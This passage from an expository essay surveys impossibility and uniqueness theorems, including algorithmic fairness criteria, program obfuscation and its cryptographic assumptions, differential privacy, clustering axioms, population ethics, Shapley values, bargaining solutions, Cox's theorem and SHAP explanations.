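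Hedden needs only one fair method that violates a criterion to show that the criterion isn't always necessary, so this reply doesn't refute his argument against the criteria as general requirements. But his coin example doesn't rule out a narrower claim, that equal error rates are necessary when a prediction about one person relies on data about others.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes calibration, the criterion that Hedden keeps. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. COMPAS, for example, is roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 61.2 percent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women. We therefore can't tell from calibration by race what a high score means for a Black woman. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every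 group, since for any other predictor we can define a group containing only the people it gets wrong.

Hu's argument weakens the main reason for treating calibration as special, though it doesn't affect the coin example. Defenders could require calibration only for groups that matter morally, but they would then need to argue for which groups those are, and it's hard to see how they could exclude sex. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects calibration as a requirement for a different reason: we don't assume that a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring is unfair bias, and it's unclear why algorithms should be different.

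The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes two proposals to replace the criteria with something closer to a moral complaint. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King take fairness to mean caring equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal care. In Hedden's example that ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, so the evidence would be misleading there. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it without unreasonably burdening the advantaged group. The coin method passes this test because nobody can improve on correct labels. COMPAS might not, but to find out we'd need to know what a better model could do, and we can't learn that from a table of COMPAS's past results.

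### Longer lists of criteria

In the 1960s and 1970s, long before COMPAS, researchers who studied educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they couldn't all hold at once. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts this history and proves that the standard criteria fall into three families, and that any two families conflict when base rates differ between groups, unless the scores are useless or perfect.

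The third family, alongside calibration and equal error rates, includes statistical parity, which requires a tool to flag the same share of each group. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, examines how unequal base rates make statistical parity conflict with equal error rates, and recommends checking base rates before relying on statistical parity. Suppose a tool flags 60 percent of reoffenders and 20 percent of non-reoffenders in both of our groups. It then flags 40 percent of group A and 32 percent of group B. The eight-point gap equals the difference in base rates (0.2) times the difference between the two flagging rates (0.4). If the base rates stay the same and the error rates stay equal across groups, the gap closes only if the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate.

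Matsui Smola and Smola turn this into a general limit. For a yes-or-no prediction, the amount by which a tool flags reoffenders more often than non-reoffenders can't exceed

(gap in shares flagged + larger gap in error rates) ÷ gap in base rates.

Their main theorem is about whether a longer list of criteria could prove that a model is fair. Many criteria compare one average across two groups, and groups can agree on any finite number of averages and still differ in some other way. In Hedden's example, the average label is 0.5 in both rooms, so checking only the average reveals no difference, although the labels are more spread out in room A. We could add a check on the spread, but other pairs of groups would match on both and still differ in some other way. In practice, the remaining difference may be tiny. On the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure after the two most informative checks.

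Matsui Smola and Smola call whatever difference remains "residual unfairness", but Hedden's example is a reason not to call it unfair. The people in his two rooms have different coins, so some criterion will always show a difference between the rooms, even though the method for predicting the tosses treats nobody unfairly.

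## What to change when the conditions conflict

An impossibility proof shows that the list of conditions has to change, but not how to change it. Most replies to Arrow dropped or relaxed one of his conditions. People can also choose a different aim, apply the same conditions to another kind of thing, or decide that one condition was never essential.

### Weakening a condition: program obfuscation

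Companies often want to distribute a program without revealing how it works or what secrets it contains. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand it. Practical attempts have a poor record. Barak's *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* mentions the DVD scrambling system as one that people broke.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues worked out what a perfect obfuscator would have to do. The journal version of their work, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), *On the (im)possibility of obfuscating programs*, calls the ideal a "virtual black box". Whatever someone can efficiently compute from the obfuscated code, they could also compute by running the program on inputs of their choice and reading the outputs. More exactly, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for every program P, the difference

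|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]|

is negligible. Here O(P) is the obfuscated program, and S^P means that S can run P but never sees its code.

Barak and his colleagues then found programs that no obfuscator can protect. Choose two long random passwords, α and β.

1. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and outputs 0 otherwise.
2. Program D takes another program as its input and runs it on α. D outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.
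3. Someone who has the obfuscated code of both programs can feed C to D. Obfuscation doesn't change what C does, so D outputs 1.
4. If we replace C with a program Z that always outputs 0, D outputs 0. Anyone with the code can therefore tell C from Z.
5. Someone who can only run the programs can't tell them apart. C looks exactly like Z until they guess α, and if α has 128 bits, each guess has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right.

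The two parts can be combined into one program, with the first bit of the input selecting which part runs. No obfuscator can turn this program into a black box. The proof takes more work for circuits, because a circuit's input has a fixed length and the obfuscated C may be too long to fit.

C and D have no use except to defeat obfuscators. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but cryptographers have since found black-box obfuscators for some simple kinds. Barak and his colleagues proposed a weaker condition for programs in general, called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. The condition doesn't apply to C and Z, because they give different outputs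 on α.

This condition is easy to meet if we ignore running time. The obfuscator can search through all programs in a fixed order and output the first one that does the same job as the original, so it returns the same program for any two equivalent programs. The search would take far too long, so the open question was whether an efficient obfuscator could meet the condition.

The weaker condition doesn't guarantee that anything stays hidden. If the first program in that search displays a secret, so does the obfuscated version. The condition is still useful because it ensures that our obfuscated program hides a secret about as well as any equivalent program of the same size could. Suppose one of those programs hides the secret well. Obfuscating it can't reveal more than its own code did, and nobody can tell the result from an obfuscation of our program.

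The first candidate for general programs appeared in 2013. It and its successors relied on assumptions that cryptographers had invented for the purpose, and attackers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that four older assumptions are enough:

- **Learning with errors:** nobody can efficiently tell random numbers from the results of linear equations in which every result is slightly off.
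- **Learning parity with noise:** the same holds when most of the results are exact and a few are completely wrong.
- **A pairing assumption:** certain pairs of groups, which usually come from elliptic curves, are linked by a map called a pairing. In each group, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ can't tell gˣʸ from a random element.
- **A local generator:** some function stretches n random bits into a longer string that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

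The theorem assumes that attackers need at least 2^(λ^c) time to solve these problems, for some positive c, however small, where λ measures the size of the problem.

In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related belief, the exponential time hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT (the satisfiability problem with three variables in each clause) takes time 2^(δn) for n variables and some fixed δ above zero. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent that grows like n log log n/√(log n). This matters for the local generator because finding the random bits that produced a given output is also a satisfiability problem. But the new exponent still outgrows n^c for every c below 1, and Jain and colleagues need only some c above zero. Complexity theorists have meanwhile weakened their own condition. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues,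 2026) defends a hypothesis that rules out only algorithms running in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for a fixed ε above zero, and shows that much of the old theory survives with it.

The refutation has no practical effect yet either. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) examines one form of the algorithm and finds that its guaranteed running time is longer than that of trying all 2ⁿ possibilities until the number of variables and clauses has more than 300 million digits.

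The pairing assumption is in more doubt. Anyone who can recover x from gˣ can compute gˣʸ and break the assumption. In late October, researchers in Bochum published a method for doing this on elliptic curves over b-bit prime fields. The exponent in its running time grows like b/(log b)^(1/4), as kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz. This doesn't refute the assumption either, because the running time is only just below exponential. The pairing already lets attackers move the problem into a finite field, where they have had asymptotically faster methods for decades.

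Then in December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the systems. Most of the credible guesses that Torpey (2026) collects in *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* involve elliptic curves. One unconfirmed rumour is that an attack reduces the work needed to break a 256-bit curve from about 2¹²⁸ operations to 2⁸⁵, or to 2^(n/3) for an n-bit curve. Such an attack would call for larger keys, but it would still take exponential time. If the real attack is much faster than rumoured, the theorem could lose one of its four supports. Cryptographers already knew in 2020 that a large quantum computer would remove the same support.

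The news about learning with errors is better. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed separate results from Anthropic's attacks on lattices, the grids of points behind this assumption. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but no improvement against the unstructured ones that Jain and colleagues rely on. In June, *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still called learning parity with noise a foundational assumption, though the paper studied a binary version and was written before the autumn's results.

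So none of the published attacks described here breaks any of the four assumptions in the form the theorem needs. But the construction is too slow to use. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026) puts the running time of such schemes above λ¹⁰, with λ usually 100 or 120, and calls it "galactic". His *Obfuscation (Part II)* describes a newer design that is much faster but still too slow, and that relies on less tested assumptions.

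### Replacing the aim: privacy in databases

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set the goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database, such as a census table, that they couldn't learn without it. *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015) compares this to the usual standard for encryption, under which an eavesdropper gains nothing from seeing an encrypted message.

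The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved in 2006 that a useful database can't meet this goal. In her example, a woman's exact height is private, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Somebody already knows that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That clue reveals little by itself, but they can work out her height by looking up the average in the database.

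The same trick works for any secret. If people learn something from a database that they couldn't have predicted, someone could have used that answer as a key to encrypt the secret, so that only a person who has the answer can read it. Only a database that teaches nobody anything is safe against every such clue. Encryption avoids this problem because the eavesdropper isn't the intended reader, whereas the people a database serves may include someone trying to learn the secret.

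Dwork also pointed out that Terry Gross needn't be in the database for this to happen. The average would be almost the same without her, so removing her record wouldn't protect her. Dwork therefore proposed limiting the extra risk a person runs by taking part. Let M be a procedure that answers questions about a database with some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible answers,

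Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is 0, the answers don't depend on the data at all. A larger ε allows one person's data to make more difference.

Randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s, shows how this works. A researcher asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person tosses a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" on heads and "no" on tails. Someone who has cheated says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of the larger probability to the smaller is 3 for "yes" and also 3 for "no", so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

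Suppose a tax inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a person cheated. After hearing "yes", the inspector should raise that to 25 percent, which is far from proof. The researcher can still estimate the share of cheats. If a share p of the population has cheated, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 400 out of 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate is p = 2 × (0.4 − 0.25), or 30 percent. However, the margin of error is about twice what it would be if everyone simply told the truth.

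Repetition weakens the protection. If someone answers the same question ten times with new coin tosses, the ratio can reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Somebody therefore has to decide how much total privacy loss to allow, because the definition doesn't set a limit. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau adopted a version of differential privacy that allows a tiny chance of exceeding the bound. It set ε at 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts. That ε permits a ratio of more than 300 million. The actual risk may be much lower than this worst case, but the formula alone guarantees very little at that setting.

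Even with a small ε, differential privacy doesn't give Dalenius what he asked for. Someone with the clue about Terry Gross can still work out her height from a slightly noisy average. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums whether or not that smoker took part. If we counted that as a harm to the smoker's privacy, we would have to suppress the finding to prevent it.

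### Changing what the conditions apply to: clustering

A clustering method sorts points into groups using only the distances between them, as a shop might sort its customers by how similar their purchases are. Jon Kleinberg, who later co-wrote the theorem about risk scores, proposed three conditions for such methods in 2002:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the groups, so it makes no difference whether we measure in miles or kilometres.
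- **Richness:** every way of dividing up the points is the result for some set of distances. *Why I Don't Buy Clustering Axioms* (2009), a blog post, explains this as having no bias that rules out a particular grouping.
- **Consistency:** if points in the same group move closer together, or stay put, and points in different groups move further apart, or stay put, the groups don't change.

No method meets all three conditions. By richness, the method keeps every point separate for one set of distances and puts all the points in one group for another. If we multiply the second set by a number large enough to make each distance longer than its counterpart in the first, then by scale invariance the method still puts all the points in one group. But we can also get these distances from the first set by stretching distances between points in different groups, so by consistency every point must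 still be separate.

A method can still meet any two of the conditions. One family of methods links nearby points and puts all connected points in the same group. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates only richness. Linking all points within one kilometre of each other violates only scale invariance. Linking points that are no further apart than half the largest distance violates only consistency. *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, by jeremy9959, gives an example of this last failure. If three points are all one kilometre from each other, the cutoff is half a kilometre and they stay separate. Stretching one of the distances to two kilometres raises the cutoff to one kilometre, and all three points end up in the same group.

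In 2008 Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David kept Kleinberg's ideas but applied them to quality measures, which score any proposed grouping. Scale invariance now requires that the score stay the same when all the distances grow in proportion. Richness requires that every grouping, except the two trivial ones with all the points together or all separate, get the best score for some set of distances. Consistency requires that a grouping's score not fall when its groups become tighter and further apart.

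One ratio that meets all three conditions is the shortest distance between points in different groups divided by the longest distance between points in the same group. Suppose that of four towns, A and B are 1 km apart and every other pair, including C and D, is 4 km apart. We then move A and B, keeping them 1 km apart, until each is 40 km from both C and D.

| Grouping | Score before | Score after |
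|---|---|---|
| A and B together, C alone, D alone | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 |
| A and B together, C and D together | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 40 ÷ 4 = 10 |

The move only increases distances between groups in the first grouping, and that grouping's score doesn't fall. But the second grouping's score rises above it. Kleinberg's consistency forbids a method from switching to the second grouping, while Ackerman and Ben-David's version allows it. The switch looks right, since C and D are now a natural pair compared with the distant A and B. This is a reason to think Kleinberg's condition was too strong for methods, and later researchers have weakened it directly.

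Anyone who needs a single grouping still has to choose one. Always choosing the grouping with the best score is itself a method, and by Kleinberg's theorem it violates his version of consistency once there are four or more points. Applying the conditions to measures gave researchers an account of good groupings that is free of contradictions, but it didn't give them a method that meets all of Kleinberg's conditions.

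### Questioning a condition or living with the conflict: Theory X

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "Theory X" to a theory that would let us judge which of two possible populations is better. He described it by the problems it would have to solve. One concerns choices that affect who will exist. If a government uses up natural resources, people born two centuries later may have worse lives, but under another policy their parents might never have met. Those people aren't worse off than they would otherwise have been, so Theory X has to give another explanation of what is wrong with the policy.

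Theory X also has to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of at least 10 billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Ranking populations by total well-being implies this, because 10 billion people at level 100 have a total of 1,000 billion, and 2,000 billion people at level 1 have twice that.

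Comparing averages avoids the conclusion, but it implies that if everyone alive is in agony at level −100, adding more people at −90 is an improvement, because it raises the average. Another proposal is to subtract a fixed amount, such as 5, from each person's level before summing. Then a thousand new people at level 1 count as −4,000, while one new person in agony at −100 counts as −105, so on this view it's better to add the person in agony.

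These failures have a common source. Consider four conditions:

1. Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living makes a population better.
2. Of two populations of the same size, one with perfect equality and a higher average is better.
3. If Z is better than B, and B is better than A, then Z is better than A.
4. The Repugnant Conclusion is false.

| Population | People and their levels | Average |
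|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 100 |
| B | 10 billion at 101 and 9,990 billion at 1 | 1.1 |
| Z | 10,000 billion at 2 | 2 |

The first condition implies that B is better than A, and the second implies that Z is better than B. The third then implies that Z is better than A. The same steps work for any excellent population, so the three conditions together imply the Repugnant Conclusion. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a similar argument in 1989, in a paper whose title includes the phrase "impossibility of Parfit's Theory X". The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved a series of theorems from weaker conditions, which are harder to reject.

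Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, doubt the third condition, and others give up the fourth. Ng and 28 other philosophers and economists argued in a joint statement, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), that a theory of population ethics can be adequate without avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. According to a summary, *Avoiding the repugnant conclusion is not necessary*, some of them think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but wouldn't be troubled if it were, and some think it makes no sense. They agree that avoiding the conclusion has received too much attention in a field that bears on practical decisions.

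A good argument for their position is that theories that seem to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion can still lead to something close to it. Suppose 1,000 billion people already exist at level −10. Adding 10 billion at level 100 raises the average to about −8.9, but adding 100,000 billion at level 1 raises it to about 0.9. Someone who ranks populations by their average must therefore prefer adding the barely good lives to adding the excellent ones. This makes avoiding the original version a weaker reason to choose the average theory.

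There are several objections to the statement, though. Agreement among 29 people isn't an argument, especially when they agree for incompatible reasons. Also, a true theory can't have a false consequence, so anyone who is certain that the Repugnant Conclusion is false has to reject every theory that implies it. The signatories can reply that nobody should be that certain, given how compelling the other conditions are. But the same reply would protect a theory from any counterexample, as long as rejecting the theory meant giving up conditions that were compelling enough.

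Giving up the fourth condition doesn't remove the conflict either. In one of Arrhenius's theorems, the corresponding condition rules out only a worse trade, in which the vast population of barely good lives also includes some terrible ones, and the conditions still conflict. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion may still reject this trade, but anyone who ranks populations by total well-being has to accept it. For example, ten billion people at −100 and 3,000 billion at 1 have a total of 2,000 billion, twice that of ten billion people at 100.

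### Choosing a response

Weakening a condition makes most sense when the impossibility proof depends on cases that nobody needs and the weaker condition is still useful. Both are true of obfuscation. The programs C and D were constructed only for the proof, and Jain and colleagues count more than a hundred papers that use indistinguishability obfuscation. Anything that met the old condition also meets the weaker one, so earlier successes still count. But people may settle for a condition because they can meet it, without first checking that it's worth meeting.

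Dalenius's goal needed to be replaced altogether, because whether a database met it depended on what its readers already knew. No designer can control that, and a slightly weaker version would have had the same flaw. The case for a new aim is strongest when the old one requires control over something the designer can't affect. But the old word tends to stay in use after the aim changes. People who hear that their census answers are "private" may well wrongly assume they have the protection Dalenius wanted.

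Checking early whether the conditions apply to the right kind of thing may let people keep all the ideas behind them. Kleinberg's conditions conflict because a clustering method has to return one grouping, whereas a measure of clustering quality can rate two groupings highly. The check is less helpful when a problem requires a single answer. For example, a committee that replaces its voting rule with a score for each candidate still has to choose one person for the post.

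Rejecting a condition outright requires a reason from outside the theorem, because the theorem gives equal reason to reject any of the others. In population ethics, some people had such a reason because they had distrusted their intuitions about enormous numbers long before Arrhenius's proofs. For everyone else, accepting the conflict may be more honest. They can use whichever conditions apply to each decision, as the three bears could use majority voting on their porridge, and leave the rest unsettled. This works as long as the conditions agree about the choices people actually face, but they may disagree when a government decides how much to spend on preventing human extinction.

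## Checking whether the conditions pick out only one thing

Once people know that something meets their conditions, they can ask whether anything else does. For two voters, we answered this by crossing rules off a list of 81. Most characterization theorems cover infinitely many candidates, so their proofs need another method. First we check that a particular candidate meets every condition. Then we show that any other candidate that meets them must give the same answers as the first. We usually start with cases so simple that the conditions allow only one answer, and then use the conditions to extend those answers to every other case.

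### The Shapley value

Lena owns a left glove, and Rob and Rita each own a right glove. A pair sells for $1, and a single glove is worth nothing. If all three cooperate, they make $1 and have to decide how to divide it.

Lloyd Shapley published a general rule for such problems in 1953. A game, in his sense, gives the amount v(S) that each group S of players could make without the others. Here v(S) is 1 if S contains Lena and at least one other person, and 0 otherwise. Shapley proved that exactly one rule for dividing the proceeds of every game meets four axioms:

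- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players make together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group they could join get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if we combine two games by adding their amounts group by group, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

The uniqueness half of the proof has three steps.

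1. Take a simple game in which a group makes a fixed amount c if it includes everyone in some set D, and nothing otherwise. Players outside D are null players and get nothing. Players in D get equal shares by symmetry, so by efficiency each gets c divided by the number of players in D.
2. Every game is a sum of simple games, some with negative amounts. To find the amounts, we work up from the smallest groups. The amount for D is v(D) minus the amounts for all the smaller groups inside D.
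3. By additivity, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the simple games, so the axioms leave nothing to choose.

In the glove game, the pair Lena and Rob has an amount of 1, and so does the pair Lena and Rita. All three together make only 1, so their amount is 1 minus the two pairs' amounts, or 1 − 2 = −1.

| Simple game | Lena | Rob | Rita |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for Lena and Rob | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
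| $1 for Lena and Rita | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| −$1 for all three | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Glove game (sum) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

For the other half, we need a rule that meets the axioms. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, proves that this formula does:

φᵢ(v) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include player i, and n is the number of players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained the result as a player's expected worth to a randomly formed coalition. If the glove owners arrive in random order and each receives whatever their arrival adds, Lena receives $1 in the four of six possible orders where she doesn't arrive first. Rob receives $1 only in the one order where Lena comes first and he comes second.

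Other reasonable conditions pick out a different division. One is that no group should get less than it could make without the others. Lena and Rob must then get at least $1 between them, which leaves nothing for Rita. The same argument leaves nothing for Rob, so Lena takes the whole dollar. The two divisions differ even more in a market with a million left gloves and a million and one right gloves, each with its own owner. Narahari gives the Shapley values as 0.500443 for each left glove and 0.499557 for each right glove, but under the other condition every owner of a right glove gets nothing, because there is one right glove to spare.

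Someone could also reject additivity, the least obviously fair of Shapley's four axioms, and divide the money equally among all players except null players, so that each glove owner gets 1/3. Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982) gives a reason against this rule. Young replaced additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity, which requires that if a player adds at least as much to every group in one game as in another, their share must be at least as large. Suppose Lena brings $10 in cash as well as her glove. Equal division would violate strong monotonicity by raising Rob's share by $3.33, although he adds no more to any group than before. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that is strongly monotonic, so people can reach it without assuming additivity.

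Both proofs depend on comparing different games. For the glove game alone, the axioms would require only that Rob and Rita get equal shares and that the three shares add up to 1. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that the axioms don't need to hold for every possible game, only for those we can make by adding and subtracting the original game's subgames, in which some of the players contribute nothing. For the gloves, these include all three simple games in the table.

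### Nash against Kalai and Smorodinsky

Changing one axiom can also produce a different uniqueness theorem. Ann and Ben are negotiating. If they agree, Ann gains x and Ben gains y, measured in utility, and any gains with x + y ≤ 1 are possible. If they don't agree, both gain nothing. In 1950 John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a solution for all two-person problems of this kind. Its axioms, as Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, states them, amount to this:

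1. No other possible agreement would make both people better off.
2. If the problem is symmetric, both gain the same amount.
3. Changing the scale on which we measure someone's utility doesn't change the agreement.
4. If some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, it remains the choice.

The fourth axiom is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, though it isn't the same condition as Arrow's. Only one solution meets all four axioms, and it chooses the agreement with the largest product of gains.

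Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept the first three axioms and replaced the fourth with individual monotonicity. Suppose the options change so that Ann's best possible gain stays the same and, for each gain she might have, the most Ben can get is at least as high as before. Individual monotonicity requires that Ben not end up with less, and the same holds with the two people reversed. Again, only one solution satisfies all four axioms. It gives each person the same fraction of their own best possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

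Both solutions give (1/2, 1/2) in Ann and Ben's problem. If a rule then prevents Ben from gaining more than 1/2, the old agreement is still available, so Nash's fourth axiom requires it to remain his solution. But Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution changes to (2/3, 1/3), where each person gets two-thirds of their best possible gain (1 for Ann and 1/2 for Ben).

Individual monotonicity forces this answer. If we double the units of Ben's utility, each person's best gain is 1 and (2/3, 2/3) is a possible agreement. A smaller problem that contains only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2/3, 2/3) and mixtures of them is symmetric, so each person gains 2/3. Restoring the missing options leaves each person's best gain at 1, so neither person may get less than 2/3. Only (2/3, 2/3) gives both of them at least that much, and halving Ben's units again turns it into (2/3, 1/3).

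The case for Nash's solution is that nobody was going to choose the options the rule removed, so Ben has no reason to accept less. Kalai and Smorodinsky can answer that Ben's prospects did get worse, and that an agreement should reflect what each person could have hoped for. They also have an example in which Nash's solution gives an odd result. Suppose the possible agreements are (3/4, 3/4), (1, 0), (0, 1) and mixtures of these. Nash's solution is (3/4, 3/4). If (1, 0.7) becomes possible too, Ben can get at least as much as before at every level of gain for Ann, yet Nash's solution moves to (1, 0.7) and Ben's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each person about 0.77.

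I find neither argument decisive, since each relies on an intuition that the other side's example is built to offend.

Rachmilevitch suggests a compromise in which each person gets at least the smaller of the amounts the two rival solutions would give them. With the cap, this guarantees Ann 1/2 and Ben 1/3 but doesn't settle who gets the remaining 1/6. Adding Nash's fourth axiom to this guarantee leaves only Nash's solution, while adding individual monotonicity leaves only the other one.

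### A hidden assumption in Cox's theorem

A uniqueness proof can also fail because it uses an assumption that isn't on the list. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the rules of probability from common-sense requirements on belief. Write Bel(V|U) for how strongly someone believes V given U. Cox required that belief in "not V" depend only on belief in V, and that belief in two things together follow a fixed function F:

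Bel(V and V′ | U) = F(Bel(V′ | V and U), Bel(V | U)).

For probabilities, F is multiplication. The chance of both rain and wind is the chance of rain times the chance of wind given rain. Cox added assumptions about smoothness and concluded that any such beliefs are probabilities, though perhaps on a different scale.

His proof needs F to be associative, which means that F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). The argument for this is that we can work out belief in three things together in two ways and should get the same answer. This supports the equation only for values of x, y and z that occur together in somebody's beliefs. A person who considers finitely many possibilities has finitely many beliefs, so most values never occur.

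*A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 2011, first published in 1999) uses this gap to construct beliefs that meet Cox's requirements but aren't probabilities on any scale. There are 12 possibilities in four groups of three, each with a weight. Belief is almost always a share of the total weight, except in the last group. While all three of that group's members remain possible, belief in the first is lower than its share by a tiny amount that depends on a number δ, and belief in the second is higher by the same amount. The table leaves out the large multipliers that keep the groups' weights far apart.

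| Weights | Belief in the first, given the first two | Belief in the first two, given all three | Belief in the first, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F turns the first two beliefs into the third. Therefore

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19,

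F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.

The results differ, so F isn't associative. If these beliefs were probabilities on another scale, F would be multiplication on another scale and therefore associative, so they aren't. Yet Halpern proved that F can be perfectly smooth and that belief in V and belief in "not V" still add up to 1.

Halpern's *Cox's Theorem Revisited* compares several ways to repair the theorem. Jeff Paris proved a correct version in 1994 by assuming that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of beliefs comes as close to them as we like. This assumption requires infinitely many possibilities. We could supply them by adding endless tosses of a fair coin to whatever the person was thinking about, or by requiring one F to work for every finite problem at once. Both repairs rule out someone whose beliefs come in only finitely many degrees.

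Another repair is to require associativity for all numbers, including those that match nobody's beliefs. Halpern originally wrote that Cox overlooked this problem, but later acknowledged that Cox had explicitly assumed associativity in 1946. He thinks that assumption makes the theorem less persuasive, because smoothness and associativity already imply that F is multiplication on some scale. The proof also needs a further equation for the function that turns belief in V into belief in "not V", and Halpern finds it hard to see that equation as natural.

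As Halpern himself says, none of this is a reason to give up probability, which has other justifications. He also conjectures that all beliefs meeting Cox's requirements are close to probabilities, but this is a weaker conclusion than the one people had cited Cox for.

### Shapley values as explanations of predictions

Uniqueness helped make the Shapley value a popular way to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. The players are the model's input features, such as an applicant's income and address. The amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output. v(S) is the output we would expect if we knew only the features in S. The usual version is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for data in tables, and Verdinelli and Wasserman, in *Feature Importance*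 (2023), observe that most papers using them cite the axioms.

Shapley's theorem applies only after someone has chosen a game, and a model doesn't determine one. Suppose a lender's model gives people with high incomes a score of 1 and everyone else 0, and ignores addresses. Half the applicants have high incomes, and all of them live in the north of the city. The rest live in the south. We want to explain a northern applicant's score. If we know only the address, we can draw the income at random from all applicants or infer it from the address.

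| | Income filled in at random | Income inferred from address |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, knowing nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knowing only income | 1 | 1 |
| Knowing only address | 1/2 | 1 |
| Knowing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of income | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of address | 0 | 1/4 |

Both columns satisfy all four axioms. The model never uses address, but address gets a share in the second column because knowing it changes the expected score, so it isn't a null player in that game. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) therefore guarantees zero for unused features only under the first method. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), SHAP's original definition used the second method, but the most common software uses the first, which has a causal interpretation. The first method suits someone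 asking which features the model uses, and the second suits someone asking what an address reveals about the score.

Shapley explanations also depend on which of the model's outputs they explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that switching between the probability, the log-odds and the final yes-or-no decision can change which feature looks most important, and even whether a feature's contribution is positive or negative.

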